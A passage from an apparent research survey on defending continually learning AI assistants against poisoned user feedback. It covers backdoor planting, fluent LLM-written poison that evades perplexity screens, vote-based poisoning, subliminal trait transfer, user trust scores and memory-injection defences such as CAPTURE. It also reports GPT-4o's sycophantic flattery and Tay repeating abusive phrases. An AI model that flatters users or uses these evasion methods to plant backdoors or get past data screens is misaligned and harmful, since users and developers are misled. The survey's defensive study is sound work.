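Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested two of the same judges, phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*. They collected true claims about events after the models' training and kept those the models first called false. After reading correct evidence, phi4 still got 75% of them wrong and Gemini 74%.

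A smaller Llama model got only 3% wrong, but it wasn't a better judge. When Sun and colleagues gave it altered evidence that contradicted its correct answers, it kept those answers only about a third of the time. A judge that accepts whatever it reads will score well on true updates but fail on planted false ones. Among the Llama 3 models, the largest, with 70 billion parameters, best balanced accepting true evidence with resisting false evidence.

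Newer models do better when they are given the evidence directly. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested models on facts that had changed since their training, such as a footballer's club. With web search, seven model configurations answered 86 to 95% of open questions correctly. On 50 claims about sport, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters endorsed the outdated version 14 times when it had to find the right page itself, and never when the page was in its prompt. Having the page in the prompt helped a smaller model less, as Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters went from 16 errors in 49 claims to 8. A stronger current judge would therefore probably accept many of the sourced updates that phi4 and Llama 3.2 rejected, although Metales and Grabenheinrich have not yet tested one.

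They also leave open what a judge should do when sources disagree, as when the registrar's page says 1 March and a department's page says 15 March. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four recent models claims with mixed evidence and allowed "conflicting" as a verdict. The models still picked a side on 21 to 48% of the claims whose correct verdict was "conflicting". A learning filter whose judge made this mistake would write one of the two dates into the weights when it should wait.

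The source exception helped more with the real judges than it had with the simulated one. With phi4, the student learned 19% of the updates through the judge alone, 7% with the prior check added, and 47% with the exception. Lies per 1,000 learned claims fell from 23 to 16 to 9. The pattern with Llama 3.2 was similar. The exception works here because it bypasses a judge that rejects most sourced updates, but a planted source exploits the same bypass.

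The judge and the prior check may also tend to miss the same lies. The prior check held back 77% of all lies about known facts, but only 62% of those that a real judge had approved. This is weak evidence, because the judge had approved only 42 of these lies. If the pattern holds, multiplying the two checks' error rates would underestimate how often a lie gets past both.

### What each check can tell apart

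The table compares the checks on the four kinds of claim. The prior check's results are ranges across all three students, and the judges' results are ranges across phi4 and Llama 3.2.

| Check | Lie about a known fact | Lie about an unknown subject | True new fact | True update of a known fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Selects it | Selects it | Selects it | Selects it |
| Regression test on unrelated facts | Misses it | Misses it | Sometimes undoes it | Not tested |
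| Conflict with the original model | Holds back 71–81% | Holds back 29–34% | Holds back 27–33% | Holds back 67–84% |
| Real judge | Rejects 94–96% | Rejects over 99% | Accepts 65–99% with a source, none without | Accepts 30–40% with a source, 1–4% without |
| Trusted source | Admits it only if someone plants a source | Admits it only if someone plants a source | Admits it if a source exists | Admits it if a source exists and is current |

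Only the judge and the source separate true claims from false ones, and both depend on evidence that does not come from the student. No check can recognise a true claim if it has no source and its subject is unfamiliar. The university assistant would treat a student who mentions a new scholarship before the university has published it the same way as a student who invents one. Metales and Grabenheinrich suggest that the assistant should hold such claims until they are independently confirmed, but they have not yet tested this.

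### Small students and simulated sources

The largest student had 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the models people use every day. A larger model stores more facts, so the prior check would have more to compare claims with, but going from 1.5 to 3 billion parameters brought no improvement. The gaps for true new facts grew at least as much as those for lies. Two models of similar size can't establish a trend. The main result, that surprise doesn't separate lies from truths, should hold at any size because it follows from the definition of the score, but the exact percentages may well change.

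The claims were single facts in fixed sentence patterns. A real message to an assistant might contain an opinion, an instruction, or a long explanation with one wrong step that an averaged score would hide. The false claims were altered facts from a data set, not rumours that people had reason to believe or spread. Every claim appeared twice, so the test doesn't show what happens when a hundred users repeat the same falsehood.

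The sources were simulated too. The system didn't search for them, and each was one sentence that matched a claim exactly. In practice someone would have to find the right page, check that it covers the same scholarship and year, and notice if it is out of date. Metales and Grabenheinrich also did not compare their students with an assistant that looks facts up when needed instead of changing its weights. They regard retrieval as the safer default for facts that change often, which would include a thesis deadline.

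Finally, holding a claim back only postpones the decision. Even with the source exception, about 180 claims per run remained in the queue for review, and the study does not measure how much work it would take people to check them.

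## Harmful feedback that is not surprising

The lies about known facts in Metales and Grabenheinrich's stream were surprising, so a filter that rejected surprising claims would have kept them out. Many defences against poisoning, in which someone plants false or harmful material in training data, work this way. They compute the loss or perplexity of each example and discard the highest scores, on the theory that planted text looks odd. Autolearn and SuRe use the same kind of score with the opposite rule. For a score s and a threshold τ:

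surprise learner: keep x if s(x) > τ

outlier screen: keep x if s(x) < τ

At the same threshold, a surprise learner keeps the inputs that an outlier screen discards, and vice versa. If a student tells the university assistant that the thesis deadline has moved, the surprise learner learns the new date and the outlier screen rejects it, whether or not the university moved the deadline.

Reversing the rule helps only if the score separates good data from bad. A screen that removes high-scoring examples works well if a bad example outscores a good one 90% of the time, but it removes mostly good data if that happens 10% of the time. In Choi's test of Autolearn, surprise barely separated true discoveries from false passages, so neither rule would have helped much. Some developers remove the examples with the highest and lowest scores, as SynthCoder does, but this leaves in harmful examples with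 ordinary scores.

### What outlier screens catch

Screens do work against crudely poisoned training data. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) added 100 negative texts that mentioned James Bond to the training data and labelled them positive. On tasks it had never trained on, a model with 3 billion parameters then classified 92.8% of negative texts about James Bond as positive. This is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

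Wan and colleagues looked for the poison by training a model on the data for two epochs, computing its loss on every example and removing the examples with the highest loss. Removing 6.3% of the data eliminated half of the poison. After retraining, the model misclassified 35.2% of the test texts, and its accuracy on ordinary data was 3.0% lower. The screen relied on the same tendency that leads high-loss selection to collect mislabelled photographs.

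The result depended heavily on when they computed the loss.

| Training before scoring | Data removed to eliminate half of the poison |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| 2 epochs | 6.3% |
| 6 epochs | 53.2% |

After six epochs, the screen was slightly worse than deleting examples at random, which would eliminate half of the poison by removing about half of the data. By then the model had learned the poison too, so its loss on the poisoned examples was low. A developer who doesn't know which examples are poisoned has no obvious way to choose when to run the screen. Wan and colleagues also built poison that a search for wrong labels would miss, by choosing correctly labeled borderline examples that mentioned the trigger. This poison was weaker but still caused 55.6% of the test texts to be misclassified.

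Other successes also involve text that nobody tried to disguise. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes how to plant a backdoor during a language model's initial training, using crafted text that did not have to look natural. A standard quality classifier rated all of this text as low quality, and the paper concludes that a classifier or a perplexity filter could remove it. *MemPoison* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on entries that an AI agent was about to write to its long-term memory. Strict thresholds suppressed some attacks that joined pieces of text together. The same thresholds worked less well against the paper's own, more fluent entries, and they made the agent less accurate in normal use.

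### Poison that reads better than clean data

Attackers can now have a language model write the poison, which tends to lower the text's perplexity. When a model samples text from its own probabilities p, the average surprise of that text under the same model is the model's entropy, −Σ p log p, which measures its usual uncertainty. People often choose words to which the model gives low probability, so their writing usually scores higher. Another model will give different scores, but models trained on similar text tend to rate the same text as fluent.

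*Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) measured the perplexity of biased answers planted among ordinary training examples. The biased answers averaged 7.8 and the ordinary ones 14.1, so a filter that removed high-perplexity answers would have removed ordinary ones first.

Reversing the threshold is not a general solution either. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) studied planted documents that a model retrieves when it answers a question. For one set of general questions, clean documents had an average perplexity of 29.0 with a standard deviation of 101.1, and the planted ones fell within that range, averaging about 12.2 with a standard deviation of 2.1. On financial questions, the planted documents were more fluent than the clean ones, but according to the paper, a filter against low perplexity would penalise the most reliable legitimate passages.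 *Thought-Transfer* (2026) studied poisoned examples of step-by-step reasoning, which overlapped so much with clean examples that a threshold catching 15% of the poisoned ones also removed 18% of the clean ones.

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) report the most extreme reversal in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*. They built training data that hides a backdoor and also raises a model's score on a benchmark, which gives developers a reason to use it. The poisoned examples almost always had lower loss than the clean ones, so ranking by loss gave AUCs of 0.029, 0.000 and 0.000. This is probably because every poisoned example in a task follows one simple rule, such as labelling any text about AI as negative, and a model can easily predict that rule once it has trained on the data. That would also fit the finding that the high-loss screen stopped working after six epochs.

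Wu and colleagues tested 30 combinations of task, model and attack, with 2 to 10% of the data poisoned. Benchmark scores rose in all 30, and the backdoor worked on 82 to 100% of triggered inputs. A regression test that undoes an update only when scores fall would have kept all of these updates.

User-contributed data raises the same difficulty. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied an attack in which one contributor submits poisoned exchanges to make a model reveal other contributors' questions. The poisoned exchanges look like ordinary requests for a question on some topic. With 50 of them, the share of other people's mathematics questions that could be recovered almost word for word from one model rose from 2.38% to 8.84%. The best of several anomaly detectors had an F-score of 0.378 and missed most of the poison. A fact-checker would also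 have passed these exchanges, because nothing in them is false.

Some material of this kind is already on the web. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined the output of tools that opponents of AI use against programs that gather training data. One service generates code that looks normal but contains deliberate mistakes. The study found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of its samples, yet 93.6% passed a public pipeline for selecting training code, compared with 95.0% of real code. Another kind of tool traps data-gathering programs in an endless maze of generated pages. A small change in punctuation raised the share of this text that passed selection from 16.4% to 91.9%, and at least one page from such a maze has reached FineWeb, a published training data set. The pipelines tested check format and have no perplexity filter, so the results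 are about ordinary data cleaning rather than surprise. They do show that a tidy appearance reveals little about content.

### Votes on the model's own words

A user can also influence training without writing any of the text that the model learns from. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied models that learn from users' upvotes and downvotes. Their attacker is an ordinary user who decides what to ask and how to vote, but can't edit the model's responses, see the training data or alter the training process. The attacker can only lead the model to produce a false response some of the time and reward it when it does.

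Hillel and colleagues ran their main experiments on Zephyr-7B-beta and checked them on Qwen 2.5-7B, two fairly small open models. The training set usually had 2,000 examples, with 10% poisoned and the rest taken from a standard preference dataset. Most runs used KTO, a training method that makes upvoted responses more likely and downvoted ones less likely than they were before training.

The table shows how often the model chose or produced the false or insecure content after training on the ordinary user's votes.

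| Planted content | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open-ended answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented things | 5% | 51–65% | Model kept its earlier answers |
| False financial news | 34% | 81% | Model kept its earlier answers |
| Insecure code | Not reported | 53% | 60% |

The range in the first row covers two versions of the attack. Each question had only two options, so at 51% the model had lost its preference for the correct answer but had not firmly adopted the false one. The false facts had no clear effect at this scale on open-ended answers, which are closer to normal use. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the false content appeared in 16% of open-ended answers. Insecure code spread much more easily. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than to replace what it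 knows.

The researchers also measured an upper bound on how much false knowledge this kind of training can put into a model. In this test, the attacker had privileged access and could insert false examples directly into the training data. The model then gave the false answer in 97% of multiple-choice trials and 93% of open-ended ones. These rates don't measure what an ordinary user achieved.

General ability hardly changed in either case, so a developer who checked only general performance would have seen nothing wrong. On a short test of knowledge across many subjects, the model scored 63.2% before the privileged attack and 62.9% after it, and it stayed at around 60% after the ordinary user's attack.

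Adding honest votes gave limited protection. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, and suggest this is because votes on other subjects don't counteract the false claim. One user could plausibly cast a hundred votes, although a company might limit how many votes it uses from one person. Hillel and colleagues call the effects under a second training method, DPO, comparable, but the figures they report for it are much lower, at 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open-ended answers. So the size of the effect seems to depend a good deal on the training method.

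The results of Hillel and colleagues suggest how a surprise filter would behave, although they did not test one. In a separate check, Qwen produced the false response in about 47% of attempts. If the wording was always the same, the response had a total surprise of −log 0.47, or 0.76 nats. Over 15 tokens, this averages 0.05 nats per token, far below the threshold of 1 nat that Metales and Grabenheinrich used. An outlier screen would have no basis for removing the response. A surprise learner with that threshold would skip it, but would also skip a true response that the model was equally likely to give, so the low score is not evidence that the response is false.

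The score might be very different if the filter scored the claim without the surrounding conversation. Before training, the model chose the false facts about invented things only 5% of the time, so such a claim would probably be surprising on its own. Scoring claims separately could therefore expose some of these votes, but it would also flag votes for true information that the model hadn't yet learned, which is the screens' original problem.

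### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sincere feedback can mislead a model too. The GPT-4o update described at the start, which used people's ratings as a reward, reached all users on 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI, it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

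OpenAI says the sycophancy came from the combined effect of several changes, including the use of user ratings, that had each looked beneficial separately. It believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the mistake to too much weight on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records only a person's first reaction, and an answer that pleases them today may serve them badly over a month.

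OpenAI's checks also depended partly on whether people liked the model. The model generally did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users, and later said this was the wrong decision.

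Nobody had to lie or coordinate for this to happen. A user who clicked thumbs-up on a flattering answer probably did like it, so the rating accurately reflected their reaction. The mistake was to treat that reaction as a sign of a good answer. An outlier screen would not help, because approval of pleasant answers is common. If it removed any ratings, they would more likely be from the minority who objected.

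Collecting more ratings doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose each user has a 55% chance of preferring a flattering answer to an accurate one. In 100 independent comparisons, the flattering answer would win about 55, which could easily be luck. In 10,000, it would win about 5,500, which is ten standard deviations above an even split. More data averages out random mistakes but makes a widely shared preference clearer, so training follows that preference more reliably. With the university assistant, this could happen if students upvoted "you can probably still register late" because they hoped to hear it.

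OpenAI's accounts don't show how much the ratings contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. The episode is good evidence that sincere approval can get past a company's checks, but weaker evidence about how much harm the ratings did on their own. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and may block a release over the model's behaviour even when trials with users look good.

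### Traits carried by ordinary-looking data

In subliminal learning, first reported in 2025, no single piece of training data needs to be wrong or even unusual. For example, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it write lists of numbers. They discard anything that isn't a correctly formatted list and train a "student" on the rest. The student is usually a copy of the same original model without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal after training, it names cats more often than before.

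The signal appears to lie mostly in how often the teacher uses each number. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only the frequencies of the first numbers in its lists. These artificial lists passed on 40 to 92% of the effect, depending on the trait and the model.

A score for each example can easily miss such a signal. Suppose numbers that start with 7 normally make up 10% of the total, but a cat-loving teacher uses them 12% of the time. The first digit of each such number has a surprise of about 2.3 nats, which is ordinary, and a single list looks like any other. Among 10,000 numbers, about 1,200 would start with 7 rather than the usual 1,000, a gap of nearly seven standard deviations. A test on the whole data set could find the difference, but only if the developer had comparable clean data and knew what to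 count.

It is uncertain how much this matters outside experiments. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depends on the size of the adapter and on context, and disappears when training updates all of a model's weights. Qwen2.5-7B named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training with its default standing instructions, it did so in up to 50.4% of answers when tested with the same instructions, but in only about 13% when tested with none. With instructions that called the model ChatGPT in both training and testing, the figure reached 97.9%. Nief and colleagues therefore consider the effect an unstable way to pass on a trait. However, most of the continually learning language models described in earlier sections train adapters, so the effect could appear in them.

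The traits can be more complicated than a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), training on number lists raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%. Another student learned to reply in French after seeing a female name, although its lists contained no French or names. This took 90,000 lists when the student could copy the teacher's probabilities for each token, but 4.5 million when it had only the numbers.

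Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) brought the idea closer to normal training data in *Phantom Transfer*. They told a teacher model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and had it give short answers to everyday requests. They then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the target, which left answers such as "Charlotte Bronte" to the question of who wrote *Jane Eyre*. Students from other model families still picked up the preference, which generally hadn't happened with number lists.

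Draganov and colleagues tested two main screens. One looked for words that were more frequent than in a reference data set, and the other used a language model as a judge. Both caught 100% of the poisoned examples from a conventional backdoor attack that used a strange trigger word. On the Phantom Transfer data, neither caught more than 6%, about the same share as they wrongly removed from clean data. This held even when the judge was told how the attack worked and what its target was.

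The next table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target when asked for favourites, after training on data that had passed through different defences. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Defence | Ronald Reagan | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Removing 10% at random | 80% | 50% |
| Judge with full knowledge of the attack | 64% | 56% |
| Another model rewords every answer | 60% | 44% |

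Four outlier detectors, which compared numerical representations of the examples' meaning, did not stop the attack either. Such detectors need a normal majority to compare with, and most of the experiments had none because every example came from the biased teacher. But in one test the word-frequency screen had a clean version of the same data for comparison, and it still caught only 4 to 5% of the poison. The attack did weaken as the share of poisoned examples fell, unlike the vote attack, where the number of poisoned examples seemed to matter more. A small group of users would therefore find it harder to use.

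Draganov and colleagues recommend that developers also inspect a model's internals and audit it after training. Audits worked better than screens in some cases. When the researchers asked models direct questions, such as what their favourite thing was, a judge noticed something odd in 100% of tests on a model that preferred Reagan without a trigger, and in 30% of tests on a clean model. Direct questions were much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger, because the questioner would have to mention the right subject.

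## Judging the person who gives the feedback

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it. Tay soon posted racist messages and Holocaust denial, and Microsoft shut it down within a day. The company blamed a coordinated attack by some users, according to the BBC's report *Tay*. Microsoft did not explain how the attack worked, but PCWorld reported a common theory that people typed "repeat after me" followed by a phrase, which Tay both echoed and learned.

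The filters described so far mostly examine the message. A system can also keep a record of each sender and learn less from people whose earlier feedback was bad.

### Helpers and trolls in SafetyMix

In August 2022, Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States, partly to learn from their conversations. Paid online workers rated a sample of the messages people sent it. They judged 31% of the sample to be poor quality, and 42% of those messages, or about 13% of the sample, to be rude or inappropriate.

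Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, report these figures and introduce SafetyMix, a benchmark for learning from a mixture of helpful users and trolls. The task is to train a classifier that marks messages as safe or unsafe. The training set has only 200 messages from real people, grouped into simulated users with about ten messages each. Half of these users are trolls, whose labels the researchers corrupted in various ways.

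Most of the filters the researchers tried compare each user's label with a prediction. They split the data into parts and predicted the labels in each part with a model trained on the others, so that no model was tested on labels it was trained on. Filtering by example removes every label that contradicts the prediction. With two possible labels, this means the model gave the user's label a probability below 0.5 (a surprise above 0.69 nats), so this filter is an outlier screen like those in the previous section. Filtering by user removes all data from users whose labels contradict the predictions too often. A combined filter removes the worst users first, then any remaining labels that contradict the predictions.

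Another method, Soft PURR, gives each message a score based on both the message and its sender:

score(x) = α · f(x) + (1 − α) · (average f of the same user's other messages)

Here f(x) is the probability the model gave to the user's label, and α sets how much the message itself counts. Suppose α is 0.5, the cutoff is 0.5, and a label has an f of 0.4. If the user's other labels average 0.9, the score is 0.65 and the label stays. If they average 0.3, the score is 0.35 and the filter removes it. Filtering by example would remove it in both cases.

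The table shows the classifier's error rate on clean test messages. Guessing would give 50%.

| Users mixed with helpers | What they do | No filter | By example | By user | Combined | Soft PURR | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Trolls | Flip 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Master trolls | Flip labels on deliberately difficult messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
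| Lazy trolls | Often label at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Safe trolls | Mark everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Unsafe trolls | Mark everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Gaslight trolls | Send only difficult unsafe messages, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

The combined filter did best or tied for best against every kind of troll except the last. Filtering by user alone threw away too many correct labels, because a troll who flips 80% of labels still gets the other 20% right.

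All four filters did worse than no filter against gaslight trolls. Ju and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of such difficult messages, so the model had nothing to check the trolls against. That can't fully explain the result, because filtering by user caught 63% of the gaslight trolls' messages without removing any from helpers and still had the highest error rate in the table.

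### Real conversations and BlenderBot 3x

Ju and colleagues also tested the idea on 527 messages from 81 real BlenderBot 3 conversations, each rated by three paid workers. These users had not labelled anything, so the researchers took an existing safety classifier's score for each message and combined it with the average score of the person's other messages. The combined score identified bad messages better than the message's own score did. The test was small and covered only detection, with no retraining afterwards. Rude people tend to be rude repeatedly, which helps a filter of this kind, but there is no such pattern to detect when a polite student gives one wrong date.

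A year later, Meta used the conversations to train a new version, BlenderBot 3x. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* and estimate that about 30% of participants had adversarial or toxic conversations with the earlier version. Users had also given that version's replies about 94,000 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Xu and colleagues used these ratings to train a reward model, which predicts whether people will consider a reply good.

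The reward model was 80.7% accurate when trained on all the users' ratings and 82.0% after filtering by user. Training it on about 23,000 ratings from paid workers gave 88.8%, and combining those with the filtered user ratings gave 89.2%. Paying people to rate a smaller sample helped much more than working out which volunteers to ignore. The comparison somewhat favours the paid workers, because other paid workers supplied the correct answers for the test.

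Xu and colleagues then trained the chatbot towards replies that a reward model rated as good and away from those it rated as bad. In the final evaluation, people judged 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies to be good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. The reward model also learned from the paid workers' ratings and from separate safety data, so the improvement is weak evidence that filtering by user helps.

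### Trust scores based on agreement

A trust score summarises how reliable a person's past feedback has been. The true answers are usually unknown, so most such scores count agreement.

Suppose several students rate each of the university assistant's answers as correct or incorrect. Over 20 ratings, Anna agrees with the majority 18 times and Ben 6 times. Both then tell the assistant that the thesis deadline has moved to 15 March. If they use the same words in the same context, the model gives both messages the same probability, so no score computed from the text can separate them, but their agreement rates of 90% and 30% can. Twenty ratings are few, but the 95% confidence intervals (70–97% for Anna, 15–52% for Ben) don't overlap. If the majority is usually right, Anna's message deserves more weight. Ben does worse than a coin toss, so he may have misunderstood what the rating buttons mean.

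Often only one person sees each item, and there is no majority to compare with. Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues (2020), in *Some people aren't worth listening to*, studied this situation at the bank JP Morgan. A classifier sorts documents into categories, one employee checks each document, and the classifier retrains on the corrections. Their trust score compares the employee with the classifier itself:

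trust(i) = labels from user i that match the classifier's / all labels from user i

The system then ignores users whose score is below a fixed threshold or below the average. Lockhart and colleagues tested this with five simulated users on two public collections of emails and news articles. When one of the five gave random labels, ignoring that user made almost no difference, since the errors had no pattern and the other four outweighed them. When four of the five gave random labels, the filter clearly helped on the news articles but hardly at all on the emails.

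A single confused user, who consistently put some categories under the wrong heading, did much more damage. Ignoring users with below-average scores repaired this completely on the news articles, where the classifier did as well as one that was told in advance which users were reliable. On the emails it usually helped, but in a few runs it did worse than learning from everyone. Lockhart and colleagues think that the classifier's early mistakes made it disagree with reliable users, which lowered their scores. The classifier then stopped learning from those users, so it kept making the same mistakes.

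### Where agreement misleads

Agreement with the majority is a poor guide to a person's reliability when the majority is wrong or out of date. Suppose the university has moved the thesis deadline and 3 of 20 students have seen the announcement. The three give the new date and the other 17 give the old one, so the system trusts the three less. If this also happens with fees and exam rooms, the students who follow announcements most closely will get the lowest trust scores.

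One person with many accounts can create a majority. If 5 honest students give one answer to a question and 15 accounts run by a single attacker give another, each honest student agrees with 4 of the other 19 participants, or 21%, and each fake account agrees with 14 of 19, or 74%. A majority can also form without coordination, as may have happened with GPT-4o's flattery, and a score based on agreement would then count against the users who objected.

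A patient attacker can earn trust before giving false feedback. An account that gives 200 correct answers and then 10 false ones still has a score of 95%. Giving recent behaviour more weight helps. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a shared memory for AI agents that lowers an agent's trust score as signs of bad behaviour accumulate. In a test with an agent that behaved well before it began to insert contradictions, its score fell by 72%. But an honest source that reports real changes also contradicts the memory, so it would presumably lose trust in the same way.

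New accounts have no record. Someone who has given two ratings and agreed with the majority both times scores 100%, but the confidence interval runs from 34% to 100%. If the system ignores ratings from new accounts, it learns nothing from most people who only use it occasionally, but if it trusts them, a banned troll can open another account.

People can also be reliable about one thing and not another. On the emails, Lockhart and colleagues' confused user labelled messages about computer graphics and the Middle East correctly but filed medicine under graphics and space under the Middle East. Filtering on a single score of about 50% would discard the good labels with the bad. Similarly, in the BlenderBot 3 data, even in adversarial conversations, paid workers approved of 81% of the replies that users had liked, compared with 77% of unrated replies. People who were abusive in conversation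 could evidently still give useful ratings. Separate scores for each subject would handle such cases, but they need more data. Anna's 20 ratings, spread over four subjects, leave only five for each.

### Grading every step a claim has passed through

A claim may pass through several people or systems before it reaches the AI system. A student may repeat what a friend read in a document that another AI system summarised, and a trust score for the student covers only the last step. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) therefore argues that each item in an AI agent's memory should carry a record of its provenance, meaning where it came from, how it has changed and whether it is still valid. SuperLocalMemory stores such a record, including who wrote each entry and how trusted the writer was at the time. If a source turns out to be bad, an administrator can find everything it wrote.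 This is practical for stored text, but once a claim has changed a model's weights, there is no separate entry to delete.

*Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) proposes grading the chain of sources as well as recording it. The method comes from hadith scholarship, in which Muslim scholars judged reports about the Prophet Muhammad partly by the reliability of every person who had passed them on. Each source, program or model in a chain gets a grade for each subject, and the chain normally gets the grade of its weakest link. A report from the registrar that reaches the assistant through Ben would therefore normally be graded no higher than Ben. A separate check compares the report's content with what the system already holds. The grade and the check together determine whether the system uses the claim, sends it to a person or sets it aside.

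Raja tested this on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, which passed through simulated processing steps that introduced errors at known rates. Each claim went through one of two programs for extracting text and one of two models for processing it. The system correctly graded the three steps with error rates of 1%, 2% and 15%. It never graded the worst step, at 18%, because no single subject had enough of that step's claims available to check. The system set aside every claim that had passed through a step graded as unacceptable, as intended.

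The system used only 4.8% of the claims. None of these contained an introduced error, but the content check gave no verdict on most of the others, which were held for review. A simple baseline that used at least 20% of the claims had an error rate of 15 to 16%. Raja considers the comparison inconclusive, since any system can avoid errors by using very few claims. The errors were also artificial changes to correct text, so the test doesn't show how the method would handle a source that was wrong from the start.

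A claim with a weak chain can get a better grade if an independent chain corroborates it. Raja found 104 pairs of matching sentences in two textbooks by different authors, and the system upgraded the claim in every pair. In a separate test on Wikipedia articles, the system correctly did not upgrade eight claims that lacked proper support, for example because both chains used the same family of models.

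These tests show that the rule works as designed, but not that it leads to the truth. Hadith scholars looked for a common link, a person through whom several seemingly separate chains all passed. Raja's system looks for such links by comparing the names, model families and original sources in each chain, so it would miss an unrecorded student group chat or an old mistake repeated in two textbooks. A planted source, as in Metales and Grabenheinrich's test, can also look independent.

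### A changed mind or a planted instruction

Even a trusted user's messages may contain someone else's words. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes an assistant that remembers a user's preferences and then reads a sentence that contradicts one of them. The user may have changed their mind, want something different for only one project, or be joking. An attacker may also have hidden the sentence in a document.

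Existing systems often decide by how long ago the old preference was last confirmed or by which channel the new sentence arrived through. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on any rule that uses only these two facts:

rate of accepting planted claims + rate of rejecting genuine ones ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ measures how different planted and genuine claims look in timing and channel when the attacker imitates the user as closely as possible. It ranges from 0, if they look identical, to 1, if they never overlap. At 0, the share of planted claims accepted and the share of genuine claims rejected add up to at least 100%, which is no better than tossing a coin. For one fixed set of attacks, Hossain and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.34, so the two error rates had to total at least 66%. A filter that accepted only claims from the user's own channel reached that minimum, accepting 21% of planted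 claims and rejecting 46% of genuine ones.

Their system, CAPTURE, also uses the history of the conversation. A trained network chooses among six actions: keep the old preference, add a new one, limit the old one to a certain context, replace it, set the new claim aside, or ask the user. It asks when it is too unsure to choose, at most about once every twelve turns. A claim it sets aside cannot affect any answer, and the system deletes it after about two weeks unless more evidence arrives. Nine days without confirmation reduce the system's confidence in a lasting preference by 9% and in a short-term goal by 99%, not counting a learned adjustment.

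Hossain and colleagues tested this on 480 conversations with simulated users and text written by language models. The adaptive attacker in the third column had a copy of CAPTURE's weights and searched for the wording most likely to get past it.

| Method | Attacks that worked | Adaptive attacks that worked | Genuine changes followed | Jokes, typos and weak hints stored by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
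| Prefer recent statements | 51.6% | Not tested | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| Accept only the user's channel | 20.0% | 22.1% | 74.1% | 19.6% |
| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 24.7% | 83.5% | 8.9% |

CAPTURE made the best trade-off against ordinary attacks. It was no safer than the channel filter against the adaptive attacker, though it still followed more of the genuine changes. A simpler network trained on the same labels held ordinary attacks to 15.9%, so much of the gain came from training on labelled examples.

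In the hardest attacks, a claim was planted in a document, and the user later pasted a passage from that document into the chat. The text therefore arrived through the user's channel. These attacks succeeded 43.6% of the time against the channel filter and 17.5% of the time against CAPTURE. With adaptive wording, their success rate against CAPTURE rose to 38.1%.

In another test, 40 real people used an assistant for two to three weeks. The researchers later replayed these conversations with planted attacks added. The attacks worked 12% of the time against CAPTURE and 15% of the time against the channel filter, a difference well within chance variation. Whenever CAPTURE asked a question during the replay, it received the participant's own recorded answer, so it never got a wrong reply.

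Asking users works well for preferences because they are the authority on what they want, but a student is not the authority on a thesis deadline. CAPTURE also protects only stored memories, and Hossain and colleagues do not address poisoning of a model's weights.

### Limiting the damage without finding the culprit

Designers can also try to limit how much bad data changes a system, without working out who sent the data. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, calculate such limits for models that update after every new example. They assume each example has a fixed chance ε of coming from an attacker, who can watch the model learn and choose each poisoned example accordingly.

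The single-number memory from the section on Titans gives a simple case. Suppose genuine readings are always 2, 5% of readings are false, and the system rejects anything above 12. With squared error and a constant step size, the memory's long-run average can't exceed

0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 12 = 2.5

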